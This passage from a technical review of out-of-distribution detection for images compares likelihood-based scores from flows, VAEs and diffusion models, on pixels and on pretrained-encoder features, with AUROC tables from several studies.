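For example, suppose P produces four images, A, B, C and D, equally often, and the score is 1 for A and B and 2 for C and D. If Q produces only A and C, each half the time, the score is 1 half the time and 2 half the time under both distributions, so it cannot distinguish them.

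This example may not seem very worrying, because A and C are also familiar images, and a detector that scores one image at a time should not reject them. If φ is the true density of P, the detector rejects every image that P can never produce, because those images have a density of zero. Scores that use only the upper levels are not guaranteed to reject such images.

Glow's last-scale score, c3, for example, depends only on h2, the 768 numbers that reach the last scale. Running the flow backwards with h2 from a CIFAR-10 photograph and arbitrary values for the earlier codes, z1 and z2, can produce an image that has fine detail unlike any photograph but exactly the same c3 as the original. A dataset made this way would have an AUROC of 50 under c3, however well the flow fits CIFAR-10.

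A user who assumes that the important novelty is semantic can accept this blind spot. Even then, c3 may miss new objects or flag familiar ones in unusual settings. The results on faces and scenes suggest that, at least for the VAE ratios, high scores do not reliably correspond to new subjects.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that comparing scores is useful only once researchers have specified which OOD distributions matter. For example, a likelihood ratio is the best possible test against the alternative distribution it uses, but it is less powerful against others. A benchmark with ten pairs of datasets shows this trade-off more clearly than one with two, but it still cannot cover every kind of image a user might encounter.

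Huang and colleagues prove a guarantee for VAEs by adding assumptions. They assume that most familiar and unfamiliar images are at least a distance M apart, that familiar images have a reconstruction error of at most m, where m is less than half of M, and that the encoder or decoder satisfies a smoothness condition. Unfamiliar images must then be detectable from either the latents or the reconstruction error. For example, if both smoothness constants are 1, M = 10 and m = 1, then the latent means differ by at least 10 or the reconstruction error is at least 4. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the constants are hard to measure for a real network, so a user cannot easily check whether the guarantee applies.

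Even with a better density model, detecting unfamiliar images would still require assumptions. Le Lan and Dinh (2021), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, point out that densities change when the same data are written in different coordinates. If x is uniform between 0 and 1, every value has density 1. If the same data are written as y = x², the density becomes 1/(2√y), which is 5 at x = 0.1 and 0.56 at x = 0.9, although neither value has become more or less familiar. The last-scale score is especially vulnerable to this problem because training determines the coordinates in which c3 measures density.

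Zhang and colleagues reply that a change of coordinates cannot make an impossible image possible. They attribute the inversion to estimation error and show that a tiny error can be enough. Suppose there are a million equally likely familiar images and 10,000 unfamiliar ones that should have probability zero. A model that moves 1 per cent of the probability to the unfamiliar images gives each of them a probability of one in a million, slightly more than it gives each familiar image. Its average negative log-likelihood on familiar images rises only from 13.8155 to 13.8255 nats.

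A better fit does not always improve detection. Zhang and colleagues treated a published Glow as the true distribution and trained a second one on 40,000 images drawn from it. The second model fitted these images worse, at 3.67 bits per dimension against 3.45 for the true model, but its AUROC on CelebA was higher, at 98 against 96. Havtorn and colleagues suggested that hierarchical VAEs with better likelihoods may detect OOD images better, but given this result, the suggestion needs direct tests.

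## Likelihoods computed on the features of a pretrained encoder

If pixel statistics spoil the likelihood, a density model fitted to something other than pixels should avoid the problem. Several groups have tried this with a pretrained encoder, a network already trained for another purpose. The encoder turns an image into a few hundred or a few thousand numbers, called features. The groups fit a density model to the features of the in-distribution training images and score a new image by the likelihood of its features.

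### Flows on image embeddings

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020), in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, used features from EfficientNet, a classifier trained on the labelled photographs of ImageNet. Their density model was RealNVP, a flow built from coupling layers like Glow's. The table compares its AUROC on pixels and on features:

| Test | Pixels | Features |
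|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 against SVHN | 6.0 | 73.3 |
| CIFAR-10 against CelebA | 56.0 | 100.0 |
| CelebA against SVHN | 6.3 | 100.0 |
| CelebA against CIFAR-10 | 67.7 | 100.0 |

These are all far-distribution tests. There are 1,792 features, more than half the number of pixel values (3,072), so lower dimensionality alone can't explain the improvement. Kirichenko and colleagues point instead to coupling layers, which can raise the likelihood when they accurately predict one half of their input from the other. Neighbouring pixels make this easy whatever the image shows, and a flow trained on clothing also predicted the missing pixels of handwritten digits. A list of features has no neighbouring pixels, so coupling layers can't make predictions from it in this way.

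Even on features, the flow still misranked more than a quarter of the pairs on CIFAR-10 against SVHN. But another experiment supports the diagnosis without a pretrained encoder. They used two particle-physics datasets whose inputs are already high-level measurements, training flows on one class and treating the other as OOD. AUROC was between 70.7 and 87.6, with no inversion whichever class was familiar.

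### Likelihoods from diffusion models

More recent work replaces the flow with a diffusion model, which learns to reverse the gradual addition of noise. At each noise level, a network estimates the direction in which the log-density rises fastest. These estimates define a path that carries a feature vector z(0), without any randomness, to a point z(T) in a Gaussian. If f is the velocity along the path, then

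log p(z(0)) = log p_T(z(T)) + ∫ ∇·f(z(t), t) dt

The first term is the Gaussian log-density of the end point. The integral adds up how much the path stretches space around z, as the log-determinant does in Glow. The result is the exact likelihood under the learned path, apart from numerical error and the error from estimating the divergence ∇·f randomly.

The inversion also occurs in diffusion models. In *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations*, Ding, Aleksandrauskas and colleagues (2025) trained one on CIFAR-10 images, and it assigned higher likelihoods to SVHN. When they instead trained a diffusion model on features from a CIFAR-10 classifier, the likelihood became a useful score.

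### A classifier trained on the same images

*Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Järve, Haavel and Kull, 2025) tested this approach on the OpenOOD benchmarks. The encoders are OpenOOD's ResNet-18 classifiers, each trained on the in-distribution dataset with class labels and no outside images. The density model is a variational diffusion model, which learns its own noise schedule, and it takes 512 features as input.

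The near and far results are averages over the suite's datasets of each kind. With CIFAR-100 as the training set, CIFAR-10 takes its place among the near ones. ImageNet-200, a set of 200 ImageNet classes, has its own near and far datasets. The last column gives a standard detector that measures the distance to the nearest training images in the same feature space:

| Training set | Test | Likelihood | End point only | Nearest neighbours |
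|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Near | 87.3 | 89.4 | 90.6 |
| | Far | 91.7 | 92.5 | 93.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | Near | 76.2 | 75.9 | 80.2 |
| | Far | 79.4 | 78.1 | 82.4 |
| ImageNet-200 | Near | 52.2 | 59.1 | 81.6 |
| | Far | 63.8 | 71.1 | 93.2 |

On CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 alone, the likelihood scores 86.5, compared with 60.0 for Glow's last scale. With the datasets swapped, it scores 73.1. The two results add up to well over 100, so the likelihood depends on what the model learned from its training set.

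The likelihood is close to chance on the near test for ImageNet-200, but nearest neighbours do well on the same features, so the features contain evidence that the likelihood does not capture. Järve and colleagues suspect that their network was too small for 200 classes. Even a Gaussian with independent components did better, scoring 70.9 on the near test and 77.2 on the far one. On CIFAR-10 the same Gaussian scored 69.2 and 75.4, much worse than the diffusion model.

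Using only the Gaussian density of the end point, without the integral, improves the results on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-200. So the full likelihood is not necessarily the best score, even when the features are semantic.

Järve and colleagues also show when a density is the best possible score. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the best detector ranks images by the ratio p_out(z)/p_in(z), where p_out is the density of the OOD features and p_in is the density of the familiar ones. If the OOD features are spread evenly wherever familiar ones can occur, p_out is constant there, so the ratio increases as p_in decreases.

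This condition depends on the coordinates. A change of coordinates multiplies both densities by the same factor, so it doesn't change their ratio, but it does change p_in, which is the problem Le Lan and Dinh raised. Choosing an encoder means choosing coordinates in the hope that unfamiliar images are evenly spread in them. Järve and colleagues hypothesise that such coordinates always exist, but finding them seems to require knowing the OOD distribution in advance.

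### Encoders trained on larger datasets

Ding and colleagues used ImageNet-1K, with its thousand classes, as the in-distribution dataset. Their near test is ImageNet-O, and their far tests are OpenImage-O, Textures and iNaturalist. The table averages the far results and compares the diffusion likelihood, which uses no labels of its own, with nearest neighbours:

| Encoder | Its training data | Near, likelihood | Near, neighbours | Far, likelihood | Far, neighbours |
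|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | ImageNet-21K, with labels | 91.4 | 88.9 | 96.5 | 93.7 |
| DINOv2 | 142 million images, no labels | 86.0 | 86.7 | 95.6 | 95.3 |
| DINO | ImageNet-1K, no labels | 79.8 | 81.6 | 89.6 | 89.2 |
| MAE | ImageNet-1K, no labels | 66.4 | 68.6 | 62.9 | 65.9 |

Ding and colleagues claim parity with leading methods, and the ViT results support this. When they also gave the diffusion model the classifier's predicted class, it scored 93.2 on the near test and 97.4 on the far ones, while ViM, the strongest rival, scored 92.6 and 97.5. But this parity depends on the encoder. With each of five other supervised encoders, the label-free likelihood had a lower average than nearest neighbours. The gap was 3.4 to 6.5 points on the three convolutional networks, whose features have at least 2,048 dimensions, compared with 768 for ViT. Ding and colleagues suggest that modelling so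 many dimensions may require a larger density model.

The near result for ViT also needs some caution. ImageNet-O's images come from the wider ImageNet collection, outside the thousand familiar classes, so an encoder trained on ImageNet-21K has probably learned from labelled pictures of many of the supposedly new classes.

DINO and MAE make a cleaner comparison because they share an architecture, a training set and a feature size, and neither uses labels. DINO learns to produce matching outputs for different crops of the same image, while MAE learns to fill in hidden patches. On iNaturalist, the likelihood scores 86.7 with DINO's features but 41.4 with MAE's, so with MAE it ranks the iNaturalist image as more familiar in most pairs. Replacing pixels with learned features therefore does not by itself prevent an inversion. Nearest neighbours score only 48.0 on the MAE features, so the diffusion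 model is not the only cause of the low score.

In a medical test where the image source stayed the same, the scores depended heavily on the encoder. Ding and colleagues fitted the density to tumour-free tissue images and treated images with tumours as OOD. The likelihood scored 89.4 with Uni and 81.5 with another encoder, both trained without labels on tissue images, but 61.3 with DINO, which was trained on ordinary photographs. Nearest neighbours scored 88.4, 85.3 and 60.8 with the same three encoders.

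Ding and colleagues also trained diffusion models of varying quality on DINOv2 features and found that models with better likelihoods were better at detection. This differs from Zhang and colleagues' result on pixels. The pattern may not hold for every encoder, since Järve and colleagues' simple Gaussian was better at detection than their diffusion model on ImageNet-200. That result would still be consistent with the pattern if the diffusion model fitted the features worse than the Gaussian did.

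### Different encoders detect different changes

Bhuyan (2026), in *Tippett-minimum Fusion of Representation-space Diffusion Models for Multi-Encoder Out-of-Distribution Detection*, fitted the same kind of diffusion model to CIFAR-10 features from three encoders. CLIP learned from images and their captions, DINOv2 from images alone, and ResNet-50 is a standard image classifier. The AUROCs were:

| Encoder | CIFAR-100 | SVHN | Corrupted CIFAR-10 |
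|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 84.1 | 97.7 | 90.7 |
| DINOv2 | 96.3 | 85.9 | 56.8 |
| ResNet-50 | 77.0 | 76.2 | 98.1 |

With DINOv2, the near test, CIFAR-100, is easier than SVHN. DINOv2's features separate fine-grained object classes well but hardly change when noise or blur corrupts an image, so a high score on CIFAR-100 does not imply a good general detector. The encoder may well also have learned CIFAR-100 classes such as tigers and tulips from its 142 million training images.

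Bhuyan proposes predicting this from familiar images alone, by measuring how much of the variation in their log-likelihoods depends on class. The share is 24 per cent for DINOv2 and about 10 per cent for the other two encoders. Across six models, this share has a rank correlation of 0.77 with the AUROC on CIFAR-100, but the six use only three encoders.

To cover all kinds of change, Bhuyan converts each encoder's likelihood to a p-value and flags an image if the smallest is low enough. This combination scores at least 94 on textures and on each of the three tests in the table. Bhuyan also proves that, at a given threshold, the smallest p-value catches at least as many OOD images as any single encoder. The proof doesn't account for the extra false alarms that come from running several tests. Keeping the false-alarm rate at 5 per cent with three independent encoders requires a threshold of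 about 1.7 per cent. At that threshold, the combination could catch fewer OOD images than the best single encoder does at 5 per cent.

### Similarity as a control on pixel noise

Kim and Yoon use an encoder in a different way, since their density model is still a flow on pixels. A ResNet-152 classifier, trained on labelled ImageNet photographs, compares the test image with stored training images. If λ is the highest cosine similarity between their features, the method adds Gaussian noise to the test image with standard deviation

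α(1 − λ)

and then computes the flow's likelihood. With their setting of α = 0.4, a similarity of 0.9 gives noise of 0.04 and a similarity of 0.6 gives 0.16.

With ResFlow, AUROC rose from 2.6 to 99.2 on CIFAR-10 against SVHN, and from 63.5 to 98.3 on CIFAR-10 against CelebA. However, none of the ten dataset pairs tests near-distribution detection of new object classes. The test that Kim and Yoon call near-OOD uses corrupted MNIST digits, which keep their original class. The method scored 61.8 on rotated digits.

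Similarity alone did at least as well as the full method on nine of the ten pairs, so nearly all of the detection appears to come from the encoder. Kim and Yoon tried to show that the flow contributes too, by replacing the similarities with random numbers that separate the datasets only moderately. On SVHN against CIFAR-10, these numbers scored 75.9 alone and 81.6 in the full method, so the flow did add something to a weak similarity signal. But the flow's likelihood without any added noise scored 99.7 on that pair, 18 points higher than the combination.

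### Comparing the encoders with the upper levels

A pretrained encoder has usually learned from information that a hierarchical VAE lacks. The ResNet-18 used for the 86.5 result on CIFAR-100 learned from CIFAR-10's class labels, and DINOv2 learned from far more images than CIFAR-10 contains. Even DINO, which was trained on ImageNet-1K without labels or outside images, depends on its designers' choice of which crops and colour changes its output should ignore. DINO's advantage over MAE shows that the training objective matters as well as the amount of data. MAE's objective is closer to a VAE's because both reward reconstructing the image, but MAE has no latent prior or hierarchy.

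The higher scores therefore do not prove that a VAE's upper latents fail to represent objects. On ImageNet-200, the likelihood was near chance on features that worked well with nearest neighbours, so a poor score is weak evidence of poor features. LLR>k is an even less direct test of the upper latents, because it mainly measures how well they predict the lower ones.

Some densities have also been fitted to features that a generative model learned from the images. Glow's last scale is one such density, though Schirrmeister and colleagues started from a model trained on Tiny Images. The post-hoc prior is another, fitted to a VAE's single latent vector, although its score also includes the reconstruction term. It reached only 55.0 on CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100. These low scores may mean that generative training puts little class information into the features, but the density models also differ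 from the diffusion models above.

A more direct experiment would keep one hierarchical VAE fixed and treat its upper latents as encoder features. Researchers could fit a diffusion model to these features, measure nearest-neighbour distances between them, and train a simple classifier to predict CIFAR-10 classes from them. If the classifier and the distances worked well but LLR>k did not, the score would be at fault. If all of them did badly, the latents would be the more likely cause. An encoder trained without labels on the same 50,000 images would then be a fairer comparison than DINOv2.
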